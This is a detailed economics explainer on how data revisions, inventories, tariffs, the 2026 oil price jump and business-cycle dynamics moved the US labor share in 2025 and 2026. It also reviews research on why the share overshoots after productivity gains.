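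The first quarter of 2026 was revised in a similar way. In May its labor share was 54.1%, with pay growing at 3.1%, according to investingLive (2026). Hiring Lab concluded that the benefits of growth were increasingly going to business owners and investors. In June, BLS lowered the share to 53.7%. About 0.3 point of that drop came from a lower level of pay in the fourth quarter, the starting point for the first, and another 0.1 point came from a cut in first-quarter pay growth to 2.1%. BLS's August index numbers, which include an upward revision to output, imply a share of about 53.6%.

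Then BEA's annual update of September 30 undid most of these changes. The table compares annualized growth in hourly compensation before and after the update.

| Period | August 2026 data | November 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| 2025 as a whole | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.7% | 4.0% |

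The revisions barely changed pay growth for 2025 as a whole, but they moved every quarter of the year by more than a point. A revision mainly to BEA's seasonal factors would produce this pattern, because those factors shift pay between quarters without changing the year's total. In 2026, by contrast, the revisions raised both quarters. On its usual schedule, BEA would have added the first-quarter wage census in late August, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics still reported pay growth of 2.1% on September 3. Either the census made little difference at first, or BEA held it back for the annual update.

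The labor share changed less than the growth rates suggest. BLS published a labor share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026. The other November figures below come from scaling the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) to that value.

| Quarter | First published | Just before the annual update | November 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% | about 54.1% | about 54.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | about 53.6% | about 54.0% |
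| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | not yet published | 53.0% |

The second quarter's gain of about half a point came almost entirely from pay. The update raised the level of hourly compensation by 1.2% but current-dollar output per hour by only about 0.3%.

Revisions have also erased two of the year's record lows. In March, the fourth quarter of 2025 appeared to be the lowest on record, just below the third, according to FRED. In May, the first quarter of 2026 became the new low. But in the November data, the labor share was lower in the third quarter of 2025, at about 53.9%, than in either of those quarters. The second and third quarters of 2026 are still the lowest in the series.

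### How predictable are the revisions?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) warns that some revisions to quarterly wages may be large, because bonuses and stock options are volatile. It is unclear whether anyone can predict these revisions, but the best hint comes from the income tax that employers withhold from paychecks. Data on these tax receipts are available quickly and include tax on bonuses. BEA says that when the trend in receipts differs greatly from the trend in wages, a revision to wages sometimes follows.

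The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses tax withholding data to supplement its estimates, but it has not found them reliable enough to replace the payroll survey. One reason is that the receipts mix income taxed at different rates. An extra $1 billion in receipts could come from $10 billion of pay taxed at 10% or $4 billion taxed at 25%. Another reason is that the government records the tax when the money arrives, which may be in a later period than the pay. BEA adds that withholding doesn't cover untaxed income, such as many government benefits, but this affects estimates of personal income, not wages.

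In 2022, BEA's estimate of total wages was about 6%, or $665 billion a year, above the payroll survey's figure, according to Apricitas' *The $665B Wage Discrepancy*. A BLS economist attributed most of the gap to pay that the survey leaves out, such as bonuses, stock options and severance. The newsletter suggested several reasons why such pay had grown, including signing bonuses during the labor shortage and rising share prices, but noted that nobody could be certain.

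It also pointed out that if the boom in irregular pay was temporary, BEA's early estimates of 2022 wages would be too high, because BEA was extrapolating from a 2021 base that included the boom. The census would then bring the estimates down. Conversely, when share prices have risen strongly since the last census quarter, early estimates of pay are more likely to be too low. This reasoning gives the direction of the revision but not its size, and a change in bonus dates could easily outweigh this effect.

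### What an analyst can do

The simplest way to limit distortions from a single quarter is to average the labor share over four quarters. Between the August and November data, the average for the year ending in the second quarter of 2026 changed by about 0.1 point, while the second-quarter figure changed by half a point. If BEA assigns pay to the wrong quarter, the error doesn't affect the average as long as the pay stays within the year.

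Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier offers much less protection, because it still depends on two single readings, and both can be wrong. In the August data, labor's share fell by 3.3%, or about 1.8 percentage points, in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In the November data in FRED, it fell by 1.8%, or about one point. The update lowered the figure for the starting quarter and raised the figure for the final one, which removed nearly half of the apparent decline.

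Averaging over several quarters makes a lasting change slower to show up. If labor's share suddenly falls by one point and stays at the lower level, a four-quarter average shows only a quarter of the fall at first and takes a year to show all of it. Some noise also remains. Haver Analytics notes that four-quarter averages of productivity growth, one of the terms in the labor-share identity, are still volatile, and that stable patterns begin to appear only with eight-quarter averages.

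An analyst can also look at pay measures that leave out most bonuses, such as average hourly earnings from the payroll survey and the wage component of the Employment Cost Index, a BLS measure that tracks pay for a fixed mix of jobs. If BLS's hourly compensation slows sharply while these measures keep growing at the same pace, bonuses or stock pay are probably the reason. But bonuses are real income, so if employers permanently replace part of workers' salaries with bonuses, these measures will show a loss that workers haven't suffered.

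The third option is to wait for the wage census, and preferably for the annual update after it. The census alone may not be enough, since estimated pay growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 was revised down to 3.7% in June and back up to 6.0% in November.

The latest readings of labor's share are still provisional. The wage census for the second quarter of 2026 was due in BEA's late-November release, so BLS could revise that quarter again on December 8. The census for the third quarter should arrive around the end of February 2027. Until then, the third-quarter figure of 53.0% is based on the payroll survey. It is about 0.4 point below the second-quarter figure, a smaller change than the revision already made to the second quarter.

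## How do inventories, tariffs and price jumps move the labor share?

Changes in the labor share's denominator can be as misleading as changes in pay. The denominator moves when companies run down their inventories, when the government collects more in tariffs, and when prices rise faster than wages. All three happened in the United States in 2025 and 2026.

### Goods nobody has bought yet

The national accounts count a product when a company makes it, even if no one has bought it yet. Until it sells, it is part of inventories, the stock of unsold goods and materials. When companies sell more than they make, inventories fall, and BEA subtracts that fall from sales to get output.

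Output swings more than sales when firms adjust their inventories. Suppose a factory makes and sells 100 tables a month, each adding $100 of value, and pays its workers $6,000, so labor's share is 60%. Sales slip to 95 tables. The owner now has too much stock, so she makes only 90 tables a month until it is back to normal. Because she expects to need her workers again, she cuts their hours by only 4%. Pay falls to $5,760 and output to $9,000, which raises the labor share to 64%. Once the extra stock is gone, she makes 95 tables with the same hours, and the share drops to 60.6%. Labor seems to lose 3.4 points, although nobody's pay or hours changed during that drop.

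In the fourth quarter of 2025, American manufacturers' output fell at a 3.8% annual rate while hours fell at only 0.3%, and unit labor costs rose at a 10.3% rate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Two quarters later, output was growing at 5.8% and unit labor costs were falling slightly. Destocking may not fully explain the fourth-quarter jump in unit labor costs, since hourly pay also grew unusually fast that quarter, at 6.4%.

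Inventories reduce growth when companies run down stocks faster than they did a quarter earlier. In the second quarter of 2026 this took 0.7 point off annualized GDP growth, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the level of business output. If hours didn't respond, it raised the labor share by about 0.1 point, so destocking cannot explain that quarter's fall in the share and made it slightly smaller. When companies stop running down their stocks, output will rise without any extra sales, and the share should dip by 0.1 or 0.2 point.

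BEA's first GDP estimate adds another error. It comes out about a month after the quarter ends, before BEA has complete inventory data for the last month, so BEA fills the gap with assumptions. A $12 billion mistake in the quarter's change in inventories becomes nearly $50 billion at an annual rate, or 0.2% of business output, enough to move the labor share by 0.1 percentage point.

### The import rush of early 2025

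Buying imports should not change measured output. If a store imports $1 million of televisions in March to avoid an April tariff, BEA subtracts $1 million as imports and adds $1 million to inventories. But if the inventory surveys count only $700,000 of the televisions, measured output is $300,000 too low.

In early 2025 companies rushed to import before new tariffs took effect. The business sector's output seemed to fall and then recover, and unit labor costs did the reverse. The table gives annualized growth in percent, as BLS reported it in August 2026 and again in November, after the annual update.

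| Business sector | Q1 2025, August data | Q1 2025, November data | Q2 2025, August data | Q2 2025, November data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −1.1 | −0.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Hours | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hourly pay | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Unit labor costs | 7.5 | 5.2 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| Output price | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The recorded stockpiling can't explain this pattern, because it moved output in the opposite direction. According to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Inventories Including IVA, Transactions*, companies outside finance added to their inventories at an annual rate of $177 billion in the first quarter, up from $11 billion the quarter before, then reduced them at a rate of $45 billion in the second. Those swings would have added nearly 3 percentage points to the growth rate of business output in the first quarter and subtracted nearly 4 in the second.

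Uncounted inventories are a better explanation for the fall in output. Customs officials record goods as they arrive, but inventory figures come from surveys, so when imports surge, BEA can subtract goods from output before it counts them as inventory. The November data fit this explanation, since the fall in output almost disappeared. Hours also barely moved, which would be odd if production had stopped and restarted.

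But some of the weakness was probably real, because the income side of the accounts showed a similar pause. The output of nonfinancial corporations comes from income data, so uncounted televisions should not affect it much. In the August data, that output fell at a 0.3% rate in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at a 5.8% rate in the second. Lucia Mutikani of Reuters reported at the time that corporate profits fell by $90.6 billion and then rose by $65.5 billion.

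Much of the swing in unit labor costs was unrelated to imports. Their growth rate fell by 10.4 points between the two quarters in the August data, but by only 6.3 points in the November data. Nearly three-quarters of that revision came from pay, which BEA had assigned to the wrong quarters. Output per hour accounts for about 4.4 of the remaining 6.3 points, which is the most the import rush could explain. The labor share rose by only about 0.3 point and then fell by about 0.4. Still, measuring its recent decline from the first quarter of 2025 means starting from a small, temporary peak.

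AI servers raise the same problem today. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that U.S. net imports of large computers, mostly for AI, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. An imported server adds to investment and is subtracted as an import, so its net effect on GDP is zero. But if a tenth of these servers crossed the border in one quarter and were counted as investment in the next, business output would look 0.2% too low in the first quarter, and the labor share about 0.1 point too high.

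### Profits from holding stock

Rising prices create a different inventory problem. A heating-oil dealer holds 1,000 barrels that cost $60 each. The dealer normally sells them for $70, and the $10 difference covers $6 of pay and $4 of profit, so labor's share is 60%. Then oil prices jump, and the dealer must pay $90 a barrel to refill the tank and charges $100.

The margin is still $10 and the staff still earn $6 a barrel, but the barrels sold this month are the ones that cost $60. The dealer's accountant subtracts $60,000 for oil and $6,000 for pay from $100,000 of sales and reports a profit of $34,000. On those figures, labor gets $6,000 of the $40,000 left after the cost of oil, a share of 15%.

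Of that profit, $30,000 is a holding gain, earned by owning oil while its price rose rather than by delivering it. It isn't available to spend, because refilling the tank costs $90,000. BEA removes such gains with the inventory valuation adjustment (IVA), which here is −$30,000. This returns profit to $4,000 and labor's share to 60%. When prices fall, the adjustment is positive.

Price changes can produce large inventory gains because companies hold so much inventory. Nonfinancial corporations held $3.85 trillion of inventories in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Inventories Excluding IVA, Current Cost Basis, Level*, so a 1% rise in the prices of all those goods would create a gain of about $39 billion. The inventory valuation adjustment for all corporations was −$256 billion in 2021, when inflation took off, −$161 billion in 2022 and +$33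 billion in 2023, according to FRED's *Corporate Inventory Valuation Adjustment*.

The inventory valuation adjustment grew again with the latest inflation, from −$6 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to −$42 billion a year later (FRED, *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Inventory Valuation Adjustment (IVA), Transactions*). For the second quarter of 2026, subtracting the change in inventories before the adjustment (FRED, *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Inventories Excluding IVA, Current Cost Basis, Transactions*) from FRED's figure after it gives −$51 billion, or about −$203 billion at an annual rate. Leaving these inventory gains in would make the labor share of nonfinancial corporations look about 0.7 point lower.

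Profits in company accounts can include holding gains on inventories, which the adjusted figures remove. In the first quarter of 2026, unadjusted profits in FRED's *Nonfinancial corporate business* rose by $281 billion. Adjusted profits rose by only $143 billion, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' newsletter, *Monday Economic Report*. In the second quarter, unadjusted profits rose by $358 billion and adjusted profits by $310 billion, so most of that surge was not a holding gain. Part of the gap in both quarters comes from a second adjustment, which replaces the depreciation that companies report with BEA's estimate.

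The official labor shares exclude holding gains, so these gains explain none of the record lows. Because company reports include them, a profit boom in those reports can overstate how much workers lost.

### Tariffs in the denominator

GDP values output at market prices, which include the taxes that buyers pay. According to BEA, customs duties go to the government rather than to the businesses that import or sell the goods, but they still count in both GDP and GDI. BLS starts from GDP when it calculates the labor share, so tariffs are also in the denominator.

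Suppose an importer buys a lamp abroad for $50 and sells it for $80. Of the $30 difference, $18 goes to workers and $12 is profit. If the government then imposes a $10 tariff, the effect on labor's share depends on who bears it.

| | Pay | Profit | Tariff | Labor share, tariff counted | Labor share, tariff left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | $18 | $12 | $0 | 60% | 60% |
| Customers bear it (price rises to $90) | $18 | $12 | $10 | 45% | 60% |
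| Importer bears it (price stays at $80) | $18 | $2 | $10 | 60% | 90% |

If customers bear the tariff, the official share falls even though the split between wages and profits hasn't changed. The same happens if the foreign supplier cuts the lamp's price to $40. If the importer absorbs the tariff, the official share doesn't change, but the share calculated without the tax rises sharply because profits have shrunk.

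Court-ordered refunds can be used to estimate roughly how much tariffs lowered the labor share. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that some of the tariffs introduced in 2025 were unlawful, and BEA estimates that the government must repay about $166 billion. The government collected that money over roughly a year, and it equaled about 0.7% of nonfarm business output. If customers or foreign suppliers bore all of it, these tariffs lowered the BLS labor share by about 0.4 point. In the November data, the share fell by the same amount, from about 54.5% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to about 54.1% a year later. Tariffs could therefore account for the whole decline, though importers probably absorbed some of the cost.

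BEA records the tariff refunds as a one-time capital transfer in the first quarter of 2026, which affects neither GDP nor profits from current production. If BEA had counted them as profit, they would have added $664 billion to that quarter's annualized profits, more than the entire rise in profits the following quarter.

The economist Joel Prakken has calculated the labor share of private nonfarm businesses excluding taxes on production and imports. He argues that a falling share would be the surest marker of companies adopting AI agents, because cheap agents that can do a worker's job should shift income toward the agents' owners. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he reports that this share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022 but had not declined since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

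This is good evidence that the headline share overstated labor's losses in 2025, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. As the lamp example shows, a share that excludes taxes rises when importers absorb tariffs, which could hide a fall elsewhere in the economy. Prakken acknowledges that the total may hide early effects in vulnerable industries. His series also stops in the first quarter of 2026, just before the sharpest fall in the official share.

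### The price jump of spring 2026

Faster price growth accounts for most of that fall, and the identity can express its effect in points of labor share. In the first BLS estimate for the second quarter, unit labor costs grew at a 1.3% annual rate and the output deflator at 7.0%. Starting from a share of 53.6%, this gives:

53.6% × (1.013 / 1.070)^(1/4) ≈ 52.9%

The exponent converts annual rates to quarterly growth. If the deflator had grown at 2.4%, as it did in 2025, the result would have been 53.5%. BLS later revised pay and output, but this barely changed the contribution of prices.

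| | August 2026 data | November 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share, Q1 2026 | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Growth of unit labor costs, Q2 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Growth of output price, Q2 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Labor share, Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| Labor share if prices had grown at 2.4% | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| Effect of the faster price growth | about −0.6 point | about −0.6 point |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast of what would have happened without the inflation, because employers might then have given smaller raises. Within a single quarter, though, most pay is already set.

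The money from higher prices had to go to someone other than workers. BLS's measure of unit nonlabor payments covers everything in the price of a unit of output except pay, such as profits, interest, depreciation and taxes. In the November data, these payments rose at a 13.2% rate, against 1.9% for unit labor costs. BLS reported in September that profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at a 43.0% rate, the fastest since the second quarter of 2021, when prices were also starting to rise quickly.

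### How much of it was oil?

The war with Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. U.S. crude averaged $92.53 a barrel in the second quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the first, according to RBN Energy, an energy consultancy.

A jump like this cuts labor's share at an oil producer even if it drills the same way. Suppose a company sells oil at $72 a barrel, spends $22 on supplies and services, and pays its workers $15. Value added is $50 and the labor share is 30%. At $93 a barrel, value added is $71 and the share is 21%. Companies that buy fuel lose some of what producers gain, unless they can raise their own prices. The United States as a whole seems to have gained. Prices of what Americans bought rose at a 5.8% rate, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), while prices of what they produced rose at 6.4%. Prices of what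 a country produces can rise faster than prices of what it buys only if its export prices rise faster than its import prices.

Haver Analytics attributes the acceleration in prices mostly to energy, but the GDP price index excluding food and energy still rose at a 4.4% rate, well above the 2.4% growth in business output prices in 2025. By this rough comparison, energy directly explains about half of the extra inflation. Some of the rest may be fuel costs that other companies passed on.

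The evidence from profits is similarly mixed. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *US firms post sharp earnings gains in second-quarter 2026*, 38 American producers and refiners earned $62.2 billion in the second quarter and $80.5 billion in the first half, which leaves $18.3 billion for the first quarter. The increase between quarters is about $176 billion at an annual rate, more than half of the $310 billion rise in profits at domestic nonfinancial corporations. But the oil and gas figures come from company accounts, so they include holding gains and foreign operations, and they are after tax, whereas BEA's figure is before tax.

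BEA's industry data suggest a smaller role for oil prices. FRED's *Corporate profits with inventory valuation adjustments* puts the profits of companies that make petroleum and coal products at an annual rate of $46.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. During the last big oil shock, in 2022, the industry's profits rose from about that level to $106 billion within two quarters. A repeat would add $59 billion, less than a fifth of the rise in nonfinancial profits. However, the series excludes companies that only drill, which gain the most directly from expensive crude. Some drillers lost money because natural gas prices plunged in the same quarter.

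Canada's national statistical agency has itemized the contribution of oil and gas to profit growth. Investment Executive's *Iran war benefits Canadian profits* reports that the sector accounted for $7 billion of the quarter's increase in corporate profits, about a third of the total and nearly half of the rise outside finance. Oil matters more to Canada's economy than to America's, so a plausible U.S. figure is between a fifth and a half of the rise in nonfinancial profits. Oil can't directly explain the rest.

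### Which denominators remove the effect

No official quarterly measure of the labor share excludes the oil windfall. Oil companies are corporations, so their profits are in the nonfinancial corporate share as well as in nonfarm business output and GDI. Leaving out production and import taxes doesn't help, since most of the extra money went to companies rather than the government.

| Measure | Holding gains on inventories | Tariffs that buyers bear | Oil producers' windfall |
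|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share from company accounts | Included | Left out | Included |
| BLS share, compensation / GDI | Left out | Included | Included |
| Share without production and import taxes (Prakken) | Left out | Left out | Included |
| The same, without oil and gas industries | Left out | Left out | Left out |

An analyst can build the last of these measures from BEA's industry accounts, which divide each industry's value added into pay, taxes and the surplus left to businesses. BEA publishes that split annually, so it comes too late to help with a single quarter. BEA also books customs duties in wholesale trade, so a tariff can make that industry's labor share seem to collapse.

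A quicker method is to replace the actual deflator with a steadier one, as in the 2.4% calculation above. Using the 4.4% growth in prices excluding food and energy gives a second-quarter share of about 53.7% in the November data, a fall of 0.3 point instead of 0.6. This is approximate because that index covers the whole economy, not just business.

None of these corrections explains the third quarter of 2026, when inflation eased and the share still fell. Slower inflation also doesn't reverse the earlier loss. Unless oil gets cheaper and prices fall back, hourly pay would have to outgrow productivity and output prices combined by about 1.1% for the share to regain the 0.6 point. In the third quarter, pay fell further behind. After the 2022 shock, petroleum profits stayed high for about a year before dropping by more than a third in the second quarter of 2023. If oil profits follow the same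 course this time and the labor share hasn't begun to recover by mid-2027, the price jump will no longer be a good explanation for the fall.

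## How does the labor share move through a recession and recovery?

Even if statisticians measured pay, prices and output perfectly, the labor share would rise and fall over the business cycle, because employers adjust their workforce more slowly than customers adjust their spending. This can move the share by several percentage points without any new technology.

### Output falls before jobs do

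When sales drop, most employers don't lay people off at once. Layoffs mean paying severance, and replacing those workers later takes months of recruiting and training. If the slump might be short, it is cheaper to keep more workers than current output needs, a practice economists call labor hoarding.

Suppose an economy starts with output and hours both indexed to 100 and a labor share of 55%, and hourly pay and prices never change. The share is then 55% × hours / output.

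| Stage | Output | Hours | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 100 | 100 | 55.0% |
| Sales fall, employers hoard labor | 97 | 99 | 56.1% |
| Layoffs follow | 97 | 95 | 53.9% |
| Output recovers with few new hires | 101 | 96 | 52.3% |

At first employers cut hours by only 1% while output falls 3%, so each unit of output takes more paid time and labor's share rises. As the recession continues, they stop waiting for sales to recover and cut hours by more than output has fallen. When sales do recover, employers aren't sure the recovery will last, so they get the extra output mostly from the staff they kept. Because those workers are busier, output per hour ends up 5% higher than before the recession and labor's share 2.7 points lower, even though technology hasn't changed.

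Pay is the last to catch up. With hours at 96 and output at 101, hourly pay would have to rise 5.2% relative to prices to bring the share back to 55%. Workers rarely get a raise that large until employers have to compete for them, which may be years into the recovery. The share can also recover if employers have to hire again because their staff are tired or overstretched.

The labor share fell 2.7 points when measured from before the recession, but 3.8 points when measured from the labor-hoarding stage.

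### Pay, overhead staff and markups

Most employers set pay about once a year, so wages are slow to adjust when inflation changes. Suppose employers granted 3% raises because they expected 3% inflation, and a recession then holds inflation to 1%. With productivity unchanged, the labor share rises from 55% to 56.1%. A jump in prices lowers the share, as in the spring of 2026.

Pay may also be steady because employers in effect insure their workers, who accept smaller raises in good years in return for steady pay in bad ones. Ríos-Rull and Santaeulàlia-Llopis review several economic models of this arrangement in the 2006 draft of *Redistributive Shocks and Productivity Shocks*. The models correctly produce a labor share that rises in slumps, but they exaggerate the pattern. In one, the share moves 1.6 to 2 times as much as in the data, depending on how the insurance works, and in another its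 negative correlation with output is 2.75 times too strong.

Overhead labor adds to the swing even when employers don't hoard workers. A company needs roughly the same number of accountants and security guards when its sales rise or fall slightly. If 20 of the 100 hours are overhead and the rest move in step with output, a 3% fall in output cuts total hours by only 2.4% and raises the share to 55.3%. A 3% rise in output lowers it to 54.7%.

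Companies can also change their markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. Other things equal, labor's share moves in inverse proportion to the markup, so if the average markup rises from 1.20 to 1.25, the share falls from 55% to 52.8%. Markups can deepen or dampen the usual cycle in labor's share, depending on whether companies raise them in booms or in slumps.

These causes affect different terms of the identity. Hoarding and overhead affect output per hour, sticky wages affect pay growth, and markups affect prices. But a single quarter usually reflects some of each.

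### How large the normal swings are

The standard measurements come from *Redistributive shocks and productivity shocks* (Ríos-Rull and Santaeulàlia-Llopis, 2010). The 2006 draft used quarterly U.S. data from 1954 to 2004, with slow trends filtered out to isolate the business cycle. The cyclical part of the labor share had a standard deviation of 0.47 percentage points, against 1.59% for output. Its correlation with output was −0.24, so the share tended to be slightly below normal when output was above normal.

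The share also changed slowly. Its correlation with its own value one quarter earlier was 0.78. Together with the standard deviation, this implies a typical quarterly change of about 0.3 point in the cyclical part (0.47 × √(2 × (1 − 0.78))). The fall of 0.6 point in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice that size, and the fall of 0.4 point in the third was ordinary. The comparison is rough because the measure behind these statistics covers the whole economy and splits the income of the self-employed differently from BLS.

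The labor share is only weakly correlated with output in the same quarter, but it tends to be above normal four quarters after output is above normal, with a correlation of 0.47. The share is therefore lowest as a boom approaches its peak and highest about a year after the peak. This pattern held under all four definitions of the share tested, including the simple ratio of employee compensation to gross national product.

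### The share falls after a productivity gain, then overshoots

Ríos-Rull and Santaeulàlia-Llopis then asked what happens to the labor share after productivity improves unexpectedly. They measured productivity as the Solow residual, the part of output left unexplained by changes in capital and hours. They estimated a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. To separate unexpected changes in productivity from unexpected changes in how income divides, they assumed that the first can affect the labor share in the same quarter, while the second can affect productivity only in later quarters.

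In the 2006 draft, a typical productivity surprise of about 0.67% immediately lowers the labor share by 0.16 point. The share then climbs, passes its average after the fifth quarter, peaks about five years after the surprise, and drifts back. Economists call this rise above the average overshooting. Productivity surprises accounted for about 65% of the share's variation.

The size of the overshoot depends on the version of the paper. The draft's coefficients imply a peak about as far above average as the initial drop was below it. In a 2008 version, described in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Labor of a Renaissance Man* (2008), labor's share drops by just over 0.2%, rises past its average after six quarters and peaks at 0.27% above it. The peak is also larger than the drop in the published version. Ríos-Rull said the initial dip was no surprise, but that nobody had noticed the later climb.

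A fall in the labor share during the first year after a productivity gain is therefore normal, and by itself doesn't suggest that technology has permanently weakened demand for labor. But the normal fall is small, since by the draft's estimates productivity would have to jump by more than 4% in a single quarter to lower the share by a full point. Productivity grew at close to its usual rate in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so this effect can explain only a small part of that year's fall in the labor share.

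The method has two limitations. The Solow residual rises when workers whom firms kept on through a recession get busy again, so some of the measured productivity gains may be ordinary recoveries. The economists also assumed that labor's share always returns to a fixed average. That was reasonable for 1954 to 2004, when their series had no visible trend, but it rules out a permanent loss in advance. Their estimates describe how the share behaves if AI is like earlier productivity gains, but can't be used to test whether AI is like them.

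### Why would the share overshoot?

If wages always matched what an extra hour of work adds to output, and production followed the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, labor's share would never move. It does move, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

*Understanding the Dynamics of the Labor Share* (Choi and Ríos-Rull, 2009) drops the assumption of competitive wages. In its model, workers and employers take time to find each other and then bargain over pay. The model reproduced the labor share's initial fall but not its later overshoot, and variations on it also failed. A version that made capital and labor harder to substitute for each other came closer.

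Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If employers pay labor and capital what each adds to output, then:

labor's share / capital's share = constant × (capital / effective hours)^((1 − σ) / σ)

Effective hours are hours multiplied by how productive each hour is. In the Cobb-Douglas case, σ is 1 and the exponent is zero, so the shares never change. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1. Suppose labor's share is 55% and a new method makes each hour 2% more productive. Effective hours rise relative to machines, so labor's share falls to 54.5%. Companies respond by buying machines. If they end up with 2% more capital and the productivity boost then fades, labor is scarcer relative to machines than it was at the start, and its share rises to 55.5%, half a point above where it began.

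Choi and Ríos-Rull got only a modest hump with σ at 0.75, and later researchers have tried several ways to get a better fit.

With putty-clay technology, a company can choose any design for a plant before building it, as if shaping soft putty, but can't change it afterward, as with fired clay. *Labor Share and Productivity Dynamics* (Choi and Ríos-Rull, 2020) combines this with productivity gains that favor new plants and with wages set by competition. As a simplified example, suppose old plants produce $50 an hour and pay workers $27.50, a labor share of 55%, while new plants produce $60 an hour. When a tenth of all work is in new plants and pay hasn't changed, the overall labor share is 53.9%. As companies build more new plants, competition for workers raises pay everywhere to $33 an hour. Old plants can't raise their hourly output, so the overall share is 60% once half the work is in new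 plants. It returns to 55% when the last old plant closes.

Companies can switch to methods that use more or less labor, but they do so slowly because switching is costly. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2018), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, showed that these costs make capital and labor harder to substitute in the short run than in the long run. The labor share can therefore move for years and still be stable over decades. Bandyopadhyay and Ferraro (2025), in *Persistence of labor share fluctuations and overshooting*, added the time it takes to fill jobs, and their model reproduces the labor share's overshoot in U.S. data.

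Koh and Santaeulàlia-Llopis (2022), in *Countercyclical Elasticity of Substitution*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) at 0.642 in recessions and 0.481 at other times. When σ is higher, employment depends less on how much capital companies have, so a bad shock cuts jobs more deeply and for longer. Output also falls further, and output per hour falls less than it otherwise would. They warn that their estimate could partly reflect other changes, such as how hard companies run their machines. A fuller model that allows for this gave similar values, 0.665 and 0.512.

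In Rossi's *Firm Dynamics, Endogenous Markups, and the Labor Share of Income* (2015), a productivity gain attracts new companies, and the extra competition lowers markups. Labor's share can then rise above its old level. Slow-moving wages matter little in this model. They matter more in Chang and Kuo's *Labor Share Dynamics and Factor Complementarity* (2022), where sticky wages and prices make markups vary.

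Economists built all of these models to reproduce the same curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. But in the putty-clay model, labor's share recovers only if new plants spread and pull up pay at older ones, while in Rossi's it recovers only if new competitors enter. If AI's gains went mostly to a few companies that faced little competition, both processes would be weak, and past rebounds would be a poor guide to whether labor's share would recover.

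### The old pattern has weakened

Labor hoarding used to lower productivity in recessions because companies kept more staff than they had work for. Galí and van Rens (2008), in *The Vanishing Procyclicality of Labor Productivity*, whose 2019 revision covers 1948 to 2015, found that this effect has weakened. The correlation between output per hour and output fell from about 0.60 before 1985 to nearly zero afterward. The correlation between output per hour and employment went from slightly positive to between −0.60 and −0.77, depending on how they removed the trend.

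In Galí and van Rens's explanation, a company can get more or less work done by changing how many people it employs or how hard they work. Official figures record employment but not effort. If hiring is costly, companies keep their staff and let effort vary, so measured productivity falls in a slump. Galí and van Rens argue that hiring became cheaper as workers changed jobs less often and employers got better at judging who would fit, so companies came to rely more on hiring and firing. In the private sector, the volatility of hours relative to output rose by 30% to 48%.

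Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, also concluded that the main change is that companies now vary the intensity of work less. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Galí and van Rens acknowledge that output per worker doesn't turn countercyclical when employment is taken from the household survey instead of the employer survey. Other countries show no similar reversal.

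The path in the first table changes if employers hoard less labor. If they cut hours to 95 as soon as output falls to 97, the labor share drops from 55% to 53.9% without first rising to 56.1%. An economist who expects the share to rise at the start of a recession could then mistake an ordinary slump for something new.

Before 2000, the labor share typically rose in a recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026). After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, it fell more steeply and never meaningfully rebounded.

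The New York Fed economists found that the labor share's path since the pandemic looks more like the older cycles, with a sharp rise, a modest decline and then a flat stretch. They also found that almost all of the decline in the payroll share, which leaves out benefits, came from changes within industries rather than shifts between them, as it did after the previous two recessions. They concluded there is little evidence that this episode will turn out differently from past ones.

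That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Hoarding, AI and weaker bargaining power would all lower the share within industries, so separating changes within industries from changes between them can't show which is responsible. Past cycles also fall into two kinds with opposite endings. If the older pattern has returned, labor's share should rise as the expansion ages, but in 2026 it fell. The faster wage growth that usually causes a late rebound is also missing. Wage growth has been slowing since the second half of 2022, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers*.

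### Surplus staff after the pandemic

The United States has not had a recession since 2020, so the layoff lag in its usual form can't explain the labor share's record lows in 2026. A slower version, in which companies hire too many people and then increase output until they need them all, might explain part of them.

Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to produce 100 units. Expecting a boom, it hires enough people for 104 hours, but the boom doesn't come. With output still at 100, labor's share rises from 55% to 57.2%. The company then replaces people who leave but adds nobody, while output grows 2% a year. Two years later it produces 104 units in 104 hours, and the share is back to 55%.

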